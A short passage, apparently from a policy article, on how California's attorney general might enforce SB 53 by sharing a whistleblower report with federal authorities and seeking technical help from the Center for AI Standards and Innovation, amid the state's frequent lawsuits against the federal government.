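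California could also get the expertise it lacks from the federal government. SB 53 allows the attorney general to send a covered employee's report to the federal government, so the office could subpoena the logs and ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help interpret them. Neither office could both obtain the evidence and understand the problem alone. Cooperation might be difficult, though. The Assembly's April agenda also includes a request for $10 million a year for the attorney general's department to fund its legal work against the federal government, which the department had sued more than 50 times in the previous year.
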